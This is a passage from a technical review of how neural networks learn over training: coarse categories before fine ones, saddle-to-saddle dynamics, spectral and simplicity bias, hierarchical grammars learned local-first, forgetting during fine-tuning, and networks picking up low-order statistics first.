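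They also describe a case in which the broadest split doesn't come first. Suppose half of the classes are common and the other half rare, with $R$ examples of each common class for every example of a rare one. The singular values then fall into three groups:

| Distinction | Singular value | With R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the common classes | $\sqrt{R}$ | 3.16 |
| Common against rare | $\sqrt{(R+1)/2}$ | 2.35 |
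| Among the rare classes | 1 | 1 |

To test this order, Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two common digits and 10 each of two rare ones. After 13 steps, the network told the common digits apart but still got the rare ones wrong. By step 55, it recognised the rare digits as a group and confused them only with each other, and by step 60 it made no errors.

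The distinction between common and rare is the only one here that involves all four classes, yet it was learned second, although it is not a category like "animal". This reversal also requires much weaker conditions than the one for birds and fish, because one class only has to be more common than another, not unusually dissimilar from it. In ordinary text, some words are thousands of times more common than others.

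## Simplicity in nonlinear networks and the rival explanations

Image classifiers and language models are nonlinear, so what they learn doesn't split into independent modes with a formula for each. They still seem to learn simple functions before complex ones. Some researchers explain this by the saddle points that training passes, and others by the different rates at which parts of the error shrink. Supporters of a rival account think the preference for simplicity is present before training starts.

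### Narrow solutions inside wide networks

Zhang and colleagues measure complexity in neurons for a fully connected network, kernels (small pattern detectors that slide over the image) for a convolutional network, and heads (parts that determine which tokens are combined) for an attention layer.

Suppose a network with a single ReLU neuron has finished training. It computes 3·ReLU(x − 1), and its gradient is zero although some error remains. A two-neuron network can compute the same function if both neurons have the original's input weights and their output weights are 1 and 2, which add up to the original 3. Each gradient in the two-neuron network is then equal or proportional to one in the single-neuron network, so they are all zero too. But the two-neuron network could lower the loss by using its second neuron to bend the graph somewhere else, so this setting of its weights is a saddle.

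Fukumizu and Amari described copies of this kind in 2000, and also a version in which the extra neuron has zero weights. Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to convolution and attention, and added copies in which one unit's weights are a multiple of another's or a combination of several others'. These added copies matter because networks of several architectures reach them during training.

We next consider the paths between saddles. If two neurons have equal weights, they receive equal gradients and stay equal. A neuron whose weights are all zero usually stays at zero, and two ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional. In each case, we could delete one neuron, adjusting the other if necessary, without changing the function the network computes. A network of a hundred ReLU neurons whose weights are proportional within each of two groups can therefore be reduced to two neurons.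 Mathematicians call such a set of weight settings an invariant manifold, because training that starts on it never leaves it.

Training moves the network from one saddle to the next. A network with small random weights starts near the saddle at zero, where its output is zero for every input. Some weights grow much faster than the rest, which brings the network close to a manifold where it behaves as if it had only one unit. It moves along this manifold towards the best solution that one unit can express. This solution is another saddle for the full network, so the gradient almost vanishes and the loss plateaus. Small deviations from the manifold keep growing until a second unit becomes effective, and the process repeats.

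"Simple" therefore means something different in each architecture:

| Network | Earlier solutions have | Weights while one unit is effective |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Lower rank (fewer modes) | All neurons share one mode |
| ReLU | Fewer kinks | The active neurons are proportional to one another |
| Convolutional | Fewer distinct kernels | As for linear or ReLU neurons, depending on the type |
| Linear self-attention | Fewer active heads | One head is large and the others are near zero |

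Linear self-attention is a simplified form of attention that omits the softmax, the step that turns scores into proportions.

### Why some weights grow first

The process needs some weights to pull far ahead of others, and Zhang and colleagues found two causes.

In linear networks the cause is the data. While the weights are small, each mode grows at a rate set by its singular value, as in the linear theory of categories. If the weights start at a size of about ε, then by the time the strongest mode reaches full size the next one has a size of about

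$$\varepsilon^{\,1 - s_2/s_1}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two largest singular values. In the table of canaries and oaks, these were 2.65 and 1.73. Starting weights of 0.001 would leave the second mode at about 0.09, and starting weights of one millionth would leave it at about 0.008. Smaller starting weights therefore separate the stages more cleanly.

In linear self-attention, each head's contribution depends on the product of its key and query weight matrices, so it is quadratic in those weights. A head that starts slightly larger grows disproportionately faster. The simplest example is a weight $v$ that grows at the rate $v^2$. If two such weights start at 0.01 and 0.005, the second is still only 0.0099 when the first reaches 1. Under exponential growth at equal rates, the second would have reached 0.5. Chance differences in the starting weights therefore cause the gap between heads.

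The two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations. Making a linear network wider hardly changed its loss curve, because all its neurons grow along the same modes. Adding heads to linear self-attention shortened the plateaus, because with more heads the largest starting weights lie closer together and the leading head has less of an advantage. When Zhang and colleagues made all the modes in the data equally strong, the linear network left its first saddle and learned everything at once, while the plateaus in self-attention became shorter but did not disappear.

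### What is proved, and when the stages vanish

Zhang and colleagues prove that the copied solutions and the manifolds exist in all these architectures, at any depth. Their results on growth cover only two-layer networks trained with squared error, and use simplified equations that hold only while the weights are small. They argue heuristically that a network then follows a manifold closely enough to reach the next saddle, and simulations support this. For deep networks, they conjecture that the same distinction between linear and quadratic units predicts which cause applies.

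The stages can vanish for several reasons besides equally strong modes:

- Large random starting weights put the network far from every manifold with few effective units.
- A single unit may already be enough, as in a linear network with one output.
- Neurons with the tanh activation, which is smooth and S-shaped, line up while they are small, because tanh is almost linear near zero. As they grow, neurons with proportional weights stop acting like one neuron.

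A network can learn simpler solutions first without starting near a saddle. Zhang and colleagues gave a linear network large weights of low rank, and its loss fell immediately, then reached plateaus. With ordinary random weights of intermediate size, the plateaus were less pronounced, but the network still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. This more gradual progression is closer to how ResNet-50 learned ImageNet, where coarse learning was ahead of fine learning but overlapped with it.

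ReLU units are neither linear nor quadratic in their weights, so the theorems on growth don't cover them. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved a related result for two-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes. They used a slightly smoothed ReLU and small starting weights. For a neuron with input weights $v$, consider the average

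$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\phi(v, x_i)$$

where $\phi$ is the neuron's response to example $x_i$ and the label $y_i$ is +1 or −1. The value is far from zero if the neuron responds mainly to one class. Neurons that point where $G$ is most extreme grow to dominate the network, and the rest remain negligible. The number of such directions depends on the data and not on the number of neurons, so a network of a thousand neurons can behave like one of four.

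Tsoy and Konstantinov also found that complexity doesn't always keep increasing. On data with an XOR pattern, in which diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle share a label, simplicity bias grew stronger late in training. Their proof for this stage assumes that a network of four neurons converges in a particular way, which they checked by experiment.

### Deeper networks

In a network with many layers, even the weights' first escape from zero is hard to analyse. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies the direction in which a deep ReLU network's weights move as they leave zero. The direction settles while the weights are still tiny, and then the weights grow along it.

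They proved that in the fastest such direction, the deeper layers are close to rank one. More precisely, the share of the squared singular values of layer $\ell$ that lies outside the largest one is at most

$$\frac{8c}{\sqrt{\ell} - c}$$

where $c$ depends on the data and on the escape speed. The ReLUs also have little effect in these layers, because their inputs are mostly positive.

The guarantee is weak at practical depths. A share cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until $\sqrt{\ell}$ exceeds $9c$. If the escape is half as fast as its theoretical maximum, $c$ is about 2.4 and the bound becomes informative only around layer 450. In practice, much earlier layers may be close to rank one. The theorem also describes the fastest escape direction, but gradient descent could follow a slower one.

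The early layers can remain more complex than the later ones. Bantzis and colleagues give a small dataset for which, in the fastest escape, the first layer has rank two and all later layers have rank one. They therefore prefer to measure complexity by bottleneck rank, the smallest number of dimensions through which a network could pass its information at some intermediate point. They conjecture that bottleneck rank increases from one saddle to the next during training, but their theorem covers only the first escape.

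Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts for smooth activations such as tanh. The time depends on how many layers start with small weights, which they call $r$, and not on the total number of layers. If those layers start at size ε, the time grows as

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for } r = 2, \qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}\ \text{ for } r \ge 3$$

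where $\Gamma$ is the strength of the average correlation between inputs and target. With ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, the time is about 4.6/Γ for two small layers, 100/Γ for three and 10,000/Γ for four.

Their network has a single output, and the target may combine several features. All the features emerge together during the first escape, in proportions that the data fix in advance. We would expect this from the linear theory, since a table with one row of outputs has only one mode. Their analysis doesn't cover a classifier with a thousand outputs, so it doesn't rule out that such a classifier learns in stages.

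A function that needs few units can also be hard to learn. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) examines a task called sparse parity. The input is a list of $D$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at $k$ fixed positions. A network that has identified those positions needs only about $k$ units, however long the list is. But any group of fewer than $k$ inputs is uncorrelated with the answer, so it doesn't reveal which positions matter.

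Singh and colleagues studied an idealised learner that receives gradients with errors of up to $\tau$. A network's effective width is the number of independent dimensions in its hidden activity. To find which $k$ numbers in a list of $D$ are multiplied together, the learner must start with an effective width of about $D^{k-1}\tau^2$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For three numbers in a list of 100, this is $10{,}000\tau^2$, so a few units are enough only if the gradients are extremely precise. We therefore can't tell how early a network will learn a function from the number of units that can express it, because training also needs a usable signal from the data.

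### Spectral bias

In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues gave the name "spectral bias" to neural networks' tendency to learn low frequencies early. The usual explanation begins with how a training step on one example changes the predictions for others, and it does not involve saddles.

A small step on example $x'$ changes each weight in proportion to the error on $x'$ and to that weight's influence on the output there. This also changes the prediction for another example $x$, by an amount proportional to

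$$K(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_j}$$

where $f$ is the network's output and the sum runs over all the weights $w_j$. This quantity is the network's kernel. It is large when the same weights influence both outputs in the same way, so it measures how similar the two examples are for the purposes of training.

With squared error, we can collect the errors on all the training examples in a vector $e$ and the kernel values in a matrix $K$. In suitable units of time, the errors follow

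$$\frac{de}{dt} = -Ke$$

The matrix has eigenvectors, which are patterns of error that shrink without changing shape. If $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue of pattern $k$, its size is

$$e_k(t) = e_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k t}$$

Error patterns with large eigenvalues disappear first. Suppose the inputs lie evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the distance between them. The patterns are then waves around the circle. In a slow wave, neighbouring examples have errors of the same sign, so a correction at one example also helps its neighbours. In a fast wave, the errors alternate in sign, and corrections at nearby examples largely cancel. A smooth kernel therefore gives slow waves larger eigenvalues.

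For example, let the target be sin x + sin 10x, and suppose the eigenvalue falls with the square of the frequency, from 1 for the slow wave to 0.01 for the fast one. At t = 3, 5% of the slow wave's error remains, compared with 97% of the fast wave's, so the network's output follows the slow wave and misses most of the fast one. The fast wave's error doesn't fall to 5% until about t = 300.

These formulas are accurate only if the kernel stays nearly constant, as it does in very wide networks whose weights hardly move from their starting values. The saddle theories instead require weights that start small and change a great deal. Bantzis and colleagues note that networks whose kernel stays fixed can't learn some functions that other networks can. More general proofs of spectral bias don't assume a fixed kernel, but they predict only the direction of the effect, not its size.

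"Frequency" here refers to how often the answer changes as the input changes. Telling a fine checkerboard from a plain grey square requires only a low-frequency function, because the answer changes just once as the grey square gradually fades into the checkerboard, even though the checkerboard is full of image detail. If the answer instead flipped each time the picture got 1% brighter, the function would have a high frequency, even though the network could determine overall brightness from a completely blurred picture.

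The confusion may come from a popular demonstration in which the two meanings coincide. A network takes a position in a picture and returns the brightness at that point. The function it learns is the picture itself, so it reproduces blurry shapes before fine detail. An image classifier takes the whole picture as its input, so the demonstration doesn't show whether a classifier uses blurry content first. For the same reason, the blurring tests by Malashin and colleagues are evidence against an explanation based on image detail, but not against spectral bias.

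### Simplicity before training

On the rival view, networks end up with simple functions because most settings of their weights compute simple functions. Gradient descent then only has to find a setting that fits the data.

The smallest case is easy to calculate. Take one unit with two inputs, each +1 or −1, that returns the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs, so a fair lottery would give each a chance of 6.25%. If we draw $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ from the same bell curve, the chances are quite different:

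| Function | How many | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 2 | 10.8% |
| Copy or reverse one input | 4 | 10.8% |
| "And", "or" and similar rules | 8 | 4.4% |
| "Exactly one of the two" and its opposite | 2 | 0% |

Networks with hidden layers can compute all 16 functions, but they are still biased towards simple ones. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) studied small networks with seven binary inputs, which have 2^128 possible functions. Random weights produced functions with short descriptions far more often than functions with long ones. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues argued that this preference offsets the much greater number of complex functions. They predicted fairly accurately which functions SGD would find on such binary tasks by combining the preference with how well each function fit the data.

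This preference for simple functions depends on how the network is built. In *Neural Redshift*, a study of untrained networks, Teney and colleagues traced it to ReLU units, shortcut connections and layer normalisation, which keeps activity at a standard scale. With other activation functions, random weights could produce mostly complex functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, the same group searched for activation functions suited to particular tasks. For image tasks, they found functions close to ReLU. For several other tasks, including some with tabular data, activation functions that favoured more complex functions worked better.

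A preference in the untrained network explains what the trained network computes only if it survives training. In experiments by Das and colleagues, accuracy after training could still depend on the size of the starting weights. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs at a low learning rate left this dependence almost unchanged.

Enough weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, did remove the dependence on their starting size. Das and colleagues measured total decay by multiplying its strength by the sum of all the learning rates used in training. In one series, a total of about 0.94 left a spread of 17.4 percentage points between the best and worst starting sizes, while a total of about 4.7 reduced the spread to less than one point. The recipe that removed the dependence completely also reached the highest test accuracy in the study, 94.2%. Das and colleagues conclude that the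 simplicity that matters in practice comes from training, not from the untrained network.

But their experiment may be weaker evidence about simplicity than this suggests. Their ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer to a standard size. Multiplying a layer's weights by 25, the full range of the experiment, should therefore hardly change what the untrained network computes. It does, however, make the gradient 25 times smaller. Because the weights are also 25 times larger, a step of plain SGD changes them by a proportion 625 times smaller. The loss of accuracy with large starting weights could come from steps that are too small. A more direct test would compare activation functions that make untrained networks simple or complex, then measure the complexity of the trained networks under each recipe.

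### What the theories predict about categories

None of these theories mentions categories, and none implies that a network learns "animal" before "tabby" unless we add an assumption about the data.

We can see why by applying the kernel to four pictures, of a tabby, a beagle, a truck and a van. Suppose each picture has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.6 to the other member of its broad category and 0.2 to each of the remaining two. The eigenvalue for animals against vehicles is then 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2, and for tabby against beagle it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The network learns the broad distinction three times as fast, even though the four labels are unrelated. The linear theory with uncorrelated inputs could not produce this result, because it assumed that the pictures were not similar to one another.

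Now exchange the names "beagle" and "truck" and leave everything else alone. The tabby now resembles the truck, perhaps because the photographer took both pictures on the same driveway. If the network's outputs start at zero, its outputs for the tabby at t = 1 are:

| Label | Tabby resembles beagle | Tabby resembles truck |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Beagle | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Truck | 0.04 | 0.23 |
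| Van | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In the second case, the network learns to separate animals from vehicles no earlier than it learns the finest distinctions. Only the names have changed, so the functions it computes during training are exactly as simple as before, by any measure. Simplicity bias therefore can't produce hypernym bias by itself. Hypernym bias also requires pictures in the same broad category to be more similar to one another than to other pictures, by the network's own measure of similarity.

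The saddle theory needs the same assumption, because the first effective unit of a linear network learns the strongest mode in the data, and that mode separates animals from artifacts only if the difference between them is strong in the pictures. In linear self-attention, the plateaus persist even when several patterns are equally strong. The order in which such patterns are learned presumably depends on the random starting weights, so it should vary between training runs. The language models in the study by Liu and colleagues learned skills in much the same order, which suggests that random starting weights have only a small effect on the order in those models.

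The architectural account predicts which of the functions that fit the labels a network is likely to learn. It does not predict the order of learning, because drawing weights at random involves no stages.

We can also use the kernel to test the assumption about resemblance, because we can calculate it for an untrained network, before there are any labels or confusions to influence it. If ImageNet's animals are already closer to one another than to artifacts in this kernel, resemblance explains the early lead of the broad categories without circularity. The test would work best for the first few epochs, because a real network's kernel changes during training.

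## Data built from nested rules, where local patterns come first

Pictures and sentences have parts, which have parts of their own, but the theories so far treat each picture or sentence as a single item that resembles other items to some degree. To study this nested structure, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced the random hierarchy model, which generates artificial data from nested rules, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). When networks learn to predict or generate such data, they learn the smallest patterns first and the overall structure last, which looks like the reverse of learning broad categories first.

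### A grammar small enough to write out

The recipe starts from one symbol, which can serve as a class label. A rule replaces the label with a few parts, further rules replace each part with smaller parts, and so on until only visible symbols remain. Four numbers describe the model:

- $v$, the vocabulary size, is the number of different symbols at each level;
- $m$ is the number of equally likely expansions that each symbol has;
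- $s$ is the number of parts in each expansion;
- $L$, the depth, is the number of levels of rules.

A random draw fixes the rules once, before any data exist. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knows the rules can work backwards from a string to its label. Here is an example with $v = 3$, $m = 2$, $s = 2$ and $L = 2$:

| Level | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 (top) | X → PQ or RR; Y → QP or PR; Z → RQ or QQ |
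| 1 (bottom) | P → ab or ca; Q → bb or ac; R → cb or ba |

Starting from X, we might choose PQ, then "ab" for P and "ac" for Q, which gives the string "abac". The grammar can produce 24 of the 81 possible four-letter strings. The pairs "ab" and "ca" are synonyms, because both stand for P and swapping one for the other never changes the label.

Suppose a network has to predict the last letter of "aba_". The only valid pairs that begin with "a" are "ab" and "ac", so the letter must be "b" or "c". Across all strings, "c" is right three times out of four. To be certain, the network also has to use the first pair, "ab", which stands for P. Only Q or R can follow P, and "ac" is their only expansion that begins with "a", so the answer is "c". The same reasoning applies to "caa_", so a network that treats "ab" and "ca" alike has to learn it only once.

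### Signal against noise

The symbol P never appears in the data, but a network can still discover that "ab" and "ca" are synonyms, because each last letter follows "ab" as often as it follows "ca". With few examples, chance differences in the counts hide this agreement. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) calculated how many examples a network needs to distinguish the correlations from this noise.

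In their setting, the network predicts the last symbol of a string. Consider another symbol whose closest common ancestor with the last one lies $\ell$ levels up. The correlation between the two has a typical size of

$$C_\ell \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{v^3\,m^{2\ell-1}}}$$

where $f = m/v^{s-1}$ is the fraction of all possible expansions that the rules use. Sampling noise in $P$ examples has a size of about $1/(v\sqrt{P})$. The two are equal when

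$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-f}$$

The numerator counts the choices that link the two symbols. There are $v$ options for the common ancestor, $m$ for its expansion, and $m$ on each of the two branches at every level below. Each extra choice weakens the correlation, so detecting it takes more data for distant symbols than for neighbours.

A network needs fewer examples if it applies what it learns at one position to all the others. Once it recognises "ab" and "ca" as P anywhere in the string, it can use correlations with P itself, which are stronger than correlations with either pair. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues derived in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (2025) that such a network needs on the order of $v\,m^{\ell+1}$ examples. The lowest level needs only about $v\,m$, because its valid groups have no inner structure and the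 network memorises them.

For $v = 24$ and $m = 6$, and with constant factors ignored, the two formulas give:

| Level | Each position learned separately | Knowledge shared across positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 144 |
| 2 | 5,184 | 5,184 |
| 3 | 186,624 | 31,104 |
| 4 | 6,718,464 | 186,624 |

Even the largest of these numbers is tiny compared with the roughly 11 trillion strings that such a grammar can produce when $L = 4$ and $s = 2$.

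### Loss curves with steps

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on a grammar with three levels, 32 symbols and 8 expansions per symbol. As they enlarged the training set, the test loss fell in steps, at roughly the training-set sizes the theory predicted. Each step corresponds to using a larger part of the tree. By their formula, the average number of possible last symbols falls from 32 to about 8.7 with the bottom level of rules, 3.1 with two levels and 1.7 with all three. When they shortened the context, the loss stopped falling at the corresponding step.

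Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, then compared architectures on grammars with four levels. The loss of convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, fell at the rate that the formula for shared knowledge predicts. The loss of transformers followed the slower formula. To find out why, they also trained a network that processed the same small groups of symbols as the convolutional one but had separate weights for each position. It matched the convolutional network for the first two steps and then fell behind, with later steps shaped like the transformer's. The two columns in the table likewise differ only from level 3 onwards.

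The convolutional network had a large advantage because its filters matched the tree exactly. The transformers were also unusual, since they had only attention layers and predicted only the last symbol. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026), Luo, Lee and colleagues trained more conventional transformers to predict every next symbol, and the timing of the steps was consistent with the faster formula. The studies differ in both architecture and task, so we can't tell which accounts for the difference in timing.

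Tests of the networks' representations support the idea that they rebuild the hidden symbols. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues changed either a hidden symbol or only its expansion. At the first drop in the loss, the transformer's last layer responded mainly to the symbol next to the one it had to predict. It later became sensitive to hidden symbols at successively higher levels. Each time, it again became largely insensitive to a change of expansion, as expected if it represents P regardless of whether the string contained "ab" or "ca".

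The same order appears in diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data and can then generate new data from pure noise. Favero and colleagues trained them on sets of different sizes and checked whether 1,024 strings generated by each model followed the rules. Models with a medium-sized training set produced strings that obeyed the local rules but broke the global ones. For a two-level grammar, the amount of data needed for half of the strings to obey the top rules grew roughly as $m^3$, as predicted. The amount needed by a simple program that grouped synonyms by their correlations grew at the same rate. This suggests that the networks use the same information as the program, though it doesn't show that they use the same procedure.

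Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledged that they had no proof linking their argument to gradient descent. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved part of the link for classification. They showed that a deep convolutional network whose layers match the tree can learn the labels from about $m^L$ examples. But they trained the network one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the input. This method imposes the local-first order, so the proof doesn't explain why a network whose layers are all trained together would follow it.

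### Longer range in real text and images

Real sentences have no fixed tree, but their correlations also weaken with distance. Cagnetta and Wyart measured this in Shakespeare's plays, treating each character as a token, and found that the correlation fell roughly as distance to the power −1.4. If sampling noise is the limit, the data needed to use a context of length $t$ should grow as $t^{2.8}$, so doubling the context takes about seven times as much text. The losses of transformers trained with different context lengths fitted this prediction, and Wikipedia articles gave a similar result. This is stronger support than showing only the order in which patterns are learned, because the researchers measured the exponent in the text and then used it to predict the losses.

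Favero and colleagues looked for the same progression in text that a diffusion model generated. After about a billion training tokens, neighbouring words fitted together but whole sentences made little sense. As training continued, the generated words became correlated over longer and longer distances.

Their evidence from images is less clear. They compared generated and real images using the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18. The difference levelled off first in the early layers, which respond to small local features, and later in the deeper ones. But in the sample images, textures came first, then broad regions of colour and vague shapes, then recognisable parts of objects. This order is not simply from small to large, because a broad patch of colour covers more of a picture than an ear or a wheel.

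### How both orders can be true

A broad category groups many output classes, while a global rule connects distant parts of a single input, so a local pattern can reveal a broad category. For example, fur is visible in a small patch of a photograph, and many animal classes have it. A network that learned to detect fur early would follow both orders, learning local patterns before global rules and broad categories before narrow ones.

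Both learning orders may arise because networks learn the statistically strongest signal first. In linear networks, the broadest distinction usually has the largest singular value, because it involves the most items. In the random hierarchy model, neighbouring symbols have the strongest correlation, because the fewest random choices separate them. Researchers can calculate the singular values and correlations before training begins, so the explanation doesn't depend on defining the strongest signal as the one learned first.

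One way to test the account is to remove the correlations between groups of symbols and classes but keep the nested rules. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues built grammars in which every valid group of symbols, at every level and position, was equally common in all classes. Deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible strings. The networks clearly needed the correlations, but this doesn't establish that the strength of a correlation determines when a network learns it.

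Ordinary classification is a harder case for the account. With $n_c$ classes, deep networks needed about $n_c m^L$ examples, and with that many they learned the synonyms of all levels together, even though the top-level parts correlate most strongly with the label. In one experiment, with $n_c = m = 8$ and $L = 3$, the same formula implies that 64 examples would be enough if the network received those parts directly as input. It receives only the bottom symbols, for which it needs about 4,096. Once it has enough data to identify the bottom groups, it has more than enough for every level above them.

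So the account needs a qualification. Networks first learn the strongest signal they can detect in the input or in the representation they have built so far. The qualified account explains why levels appear one by one in next-token prediction and all together in classification.

In both theories the strongest signals are learned first, but for different reasons. The linear theory uses exact averages, so it has no sampling noise, and a signal half as strong takes about twice as long to learn. In the argument for the random hierarchy model, a signal has to stand out from sampling noise, so one half as strong needs four times as many examples.

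Neither theory has been tested on data with both kinds of structure. The classes in the random hierarchy model are unrelated, so it has no broad categories such as "animal", and the items in the linear theory have no parts. A better test would use nested rules in which some classes share many of their parts, and would track how one network learns both the categories and the rules. For photographs, saying that networks learn the strongest patterns first mostly redescribes the results until someone measures how strongly patches of different sizes predict broad and narrow labels.

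### Which levels a network forgets first

If a network learns local rules first and global ones last, we might expect it to lose them in the opposite order. Luo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning trained transformers on a narrower version of their original grammar. In the main experiment, the original grammar had four levels, 24 symbols and six expansions per symbol, and the narrower one kept only three of each symbol's expansions. The new data contained no new rules, so the network only had to stop using half of the old ones.

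It stopped using the bottom-level expansions first and the top-level ones last. The rules that it had learned first were therefore also the first to disappear from its output. If $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of expansions that remain, the time for level $\ell$ grew roughly as

$$t_\ell \sim m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$$

With three expansions left, level 4 takes about five times as long to forget as level 1. When the network first learned the rules, the ratio was about 1,300 by the faster formula. Luo and colleagues suggest that forgetting is quicker because the network already represents the hidden symbols and only has to change how it uses them. The time is then inversely proportional to the signal's strength, as in the linear theory, and not to its square.

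Their derivation is sound only for the bottom level, where the output depends in a simple way on the neighbouring symbol. They say it is an open problem why the formula also fits the higher levels.

The network kept its representations of the deleted rules for many steps after it stopped using those rules in its output. It still treated a deleted expansion in its context as a synonym of the remaining expansions and could use it to predict what came next. This ability eventually faded at about the same time for all three levels tested, so forgetting in the representations had no clear order by level, unlike forgetting in the output.

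Luo and colleagues attribute the slower loss of the representations to random drift in the weights. A steady push moves a weight in proportion to the learning rate $\eta$, so the number of steps needed for a given change scales as $1/\eta$. Random pushes partly cancel, so the same change takes a number of steps that scales as $1/\eta^2$. When the researchers varied the learning rate, the time for the output to change scaled as $1/\eta$, while the time for the representations to be lost scaled as $1/\eta^2$. Pulling the weights towards their original values could preserve the representations without preventing the change in output.

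They also retrained one network on the full grammar after different amounts of fine-tuning. While the representations were still intact, it relearned levels 2 to 4 faster than a new network learned them. After the representations faded, it kept this advantage only at the top level. It never had an advantage at the bottom level, because a new network learns those rules in very few steps, while the fine-tuned one first has to undo their suppression.

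Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a transformer trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. This suggests that output and representation can change at different times in real text. The experiment doesn't test the order of levels, because it removed a whole language at once.

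## Experiments that control the statistics of the input

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues could remove correlations from their data because they had written the rules that generated it. Nobody has such rules for photographs or English, but researchers can make copies of real data that keep some of its statistics and are otherwise as random as possible. If a network does equally well on a copy and on the original, then at that point in training it gains nothing from the statistics the copy lacks. Researchers have used these copies mainly to test distributional simplicity bias, networks' tendency to use averages first, then pairwise correlations, then higher-order statistics.

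### Means, covariances and higher orders

Take pictures of only two pixels, each light (+1) or dark (−1). In "plain" pictures, the two pixels match, and they are light as often as dark. In "edge" pictures, one pixel is light and the other dark, and each is equally often the light one. Every pixel averages zero in both classes, so the classes share a mean. They differ in covariance, which is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_1, x_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2)\big]$$

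where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the pixels' means and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the class. The covariance is +1 for plain pictures and −1 for edges. A network that used only averages would have to guess.

With three pixels, two classes can share their covariances as well. For example, one class could contain the pictures with an even number of dark pixels and the other those with an odd number. In both classes, every pixel still averages zero and every pair of pixels has a covariance of zero. The classes differ only in the average product of all three pixels, a third-order statistic, which is +1 in the first class and −1 in the second.

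A Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, is fully determined by its means and covariances. Random images drawn from a Gaussian fitted to a class therefore keep only that class's means and covariances. In the three-pixel example, both classes would have the same Gaussian, so a network trained only on such images could not learn how the classes differ.

### Training on copies, testing on photographs

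Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, made simplified versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the simplest version, each image was the mean picture of its class plus noise of equal strength at every pixel. For the next, they fitted a separate Gaussian to each of the three colour channels in each class.

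They could not make a copy in the same way that stopped at exactly third-order structure, because any distribution with third-order structure also has some higher-order structure. For the more detailed copies, they used networks that generate images. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on each class and checked that its images had the right means and covariances. An ordinary GAN had failed this check, although its images looked convincing. The most faithful copy was an existing set of images from a diffusion model.

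They then trained networks on each copy and on the real photographs, from the same starting weights, and tested them all on real photographs. For ResNet-18, the results were:

| Training images | What they keep | Accuracy matches training on photographs for |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copy | Means and covariances | about 50 steps |
| Wasserstein GAN | Also some higher-order structure | about 1,000 steps |
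| Diffusion model | More of that structure | about 2,000 steps |

Training ran for 200 epochs with 128 images per step, so 50 steps is about an eighth of an epoch and 2,000 steps is about five epochs. A small fully connected network, the early convolutional network LeNet, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer also went through the copies in the same order.

Random starting weights could themselves favour low-order statistics, because the sum of many randomly weighted pixels tends to follow a bell curve whatever the image. Refinetti and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. It learned faster but picked up the statistics in the same order.

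They could derive the order mathematically for a single neuron that separates two classes. Its weights first point along the difference between the class means, $m$. They then turn towards

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} m$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. If two uncorrelated features differ equally between the classes but the second has four times the variance, the weights go from (1, 1) towards (1, ¼). Fourth-order statistics come into play later still. The neuron's boundary is a straight line at every stage, so the function never becomes more complex, although the statistics behind it do. Distributional simplicity bias can therefore occur without any progression from simple functions to complex ones.

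Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal predictions, since two networks that each get 40% of photographs right may be right about different ones. The experiment shows that means and covariances are enough to produce the accuracy of the first 50 steps, but not that a network trained on photographs relies on them.

The evidence is also weaker for larger numbers of classes. On CIFAR-100, results for the Gaussian copy and the photographs matched at first in the two smallest networks, but diverged very early in the deeper ones. Flaws in the copies may partly explain this. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and 500 images can't determine a full covariance matrix for the 1,024 pixels in each colour channel.

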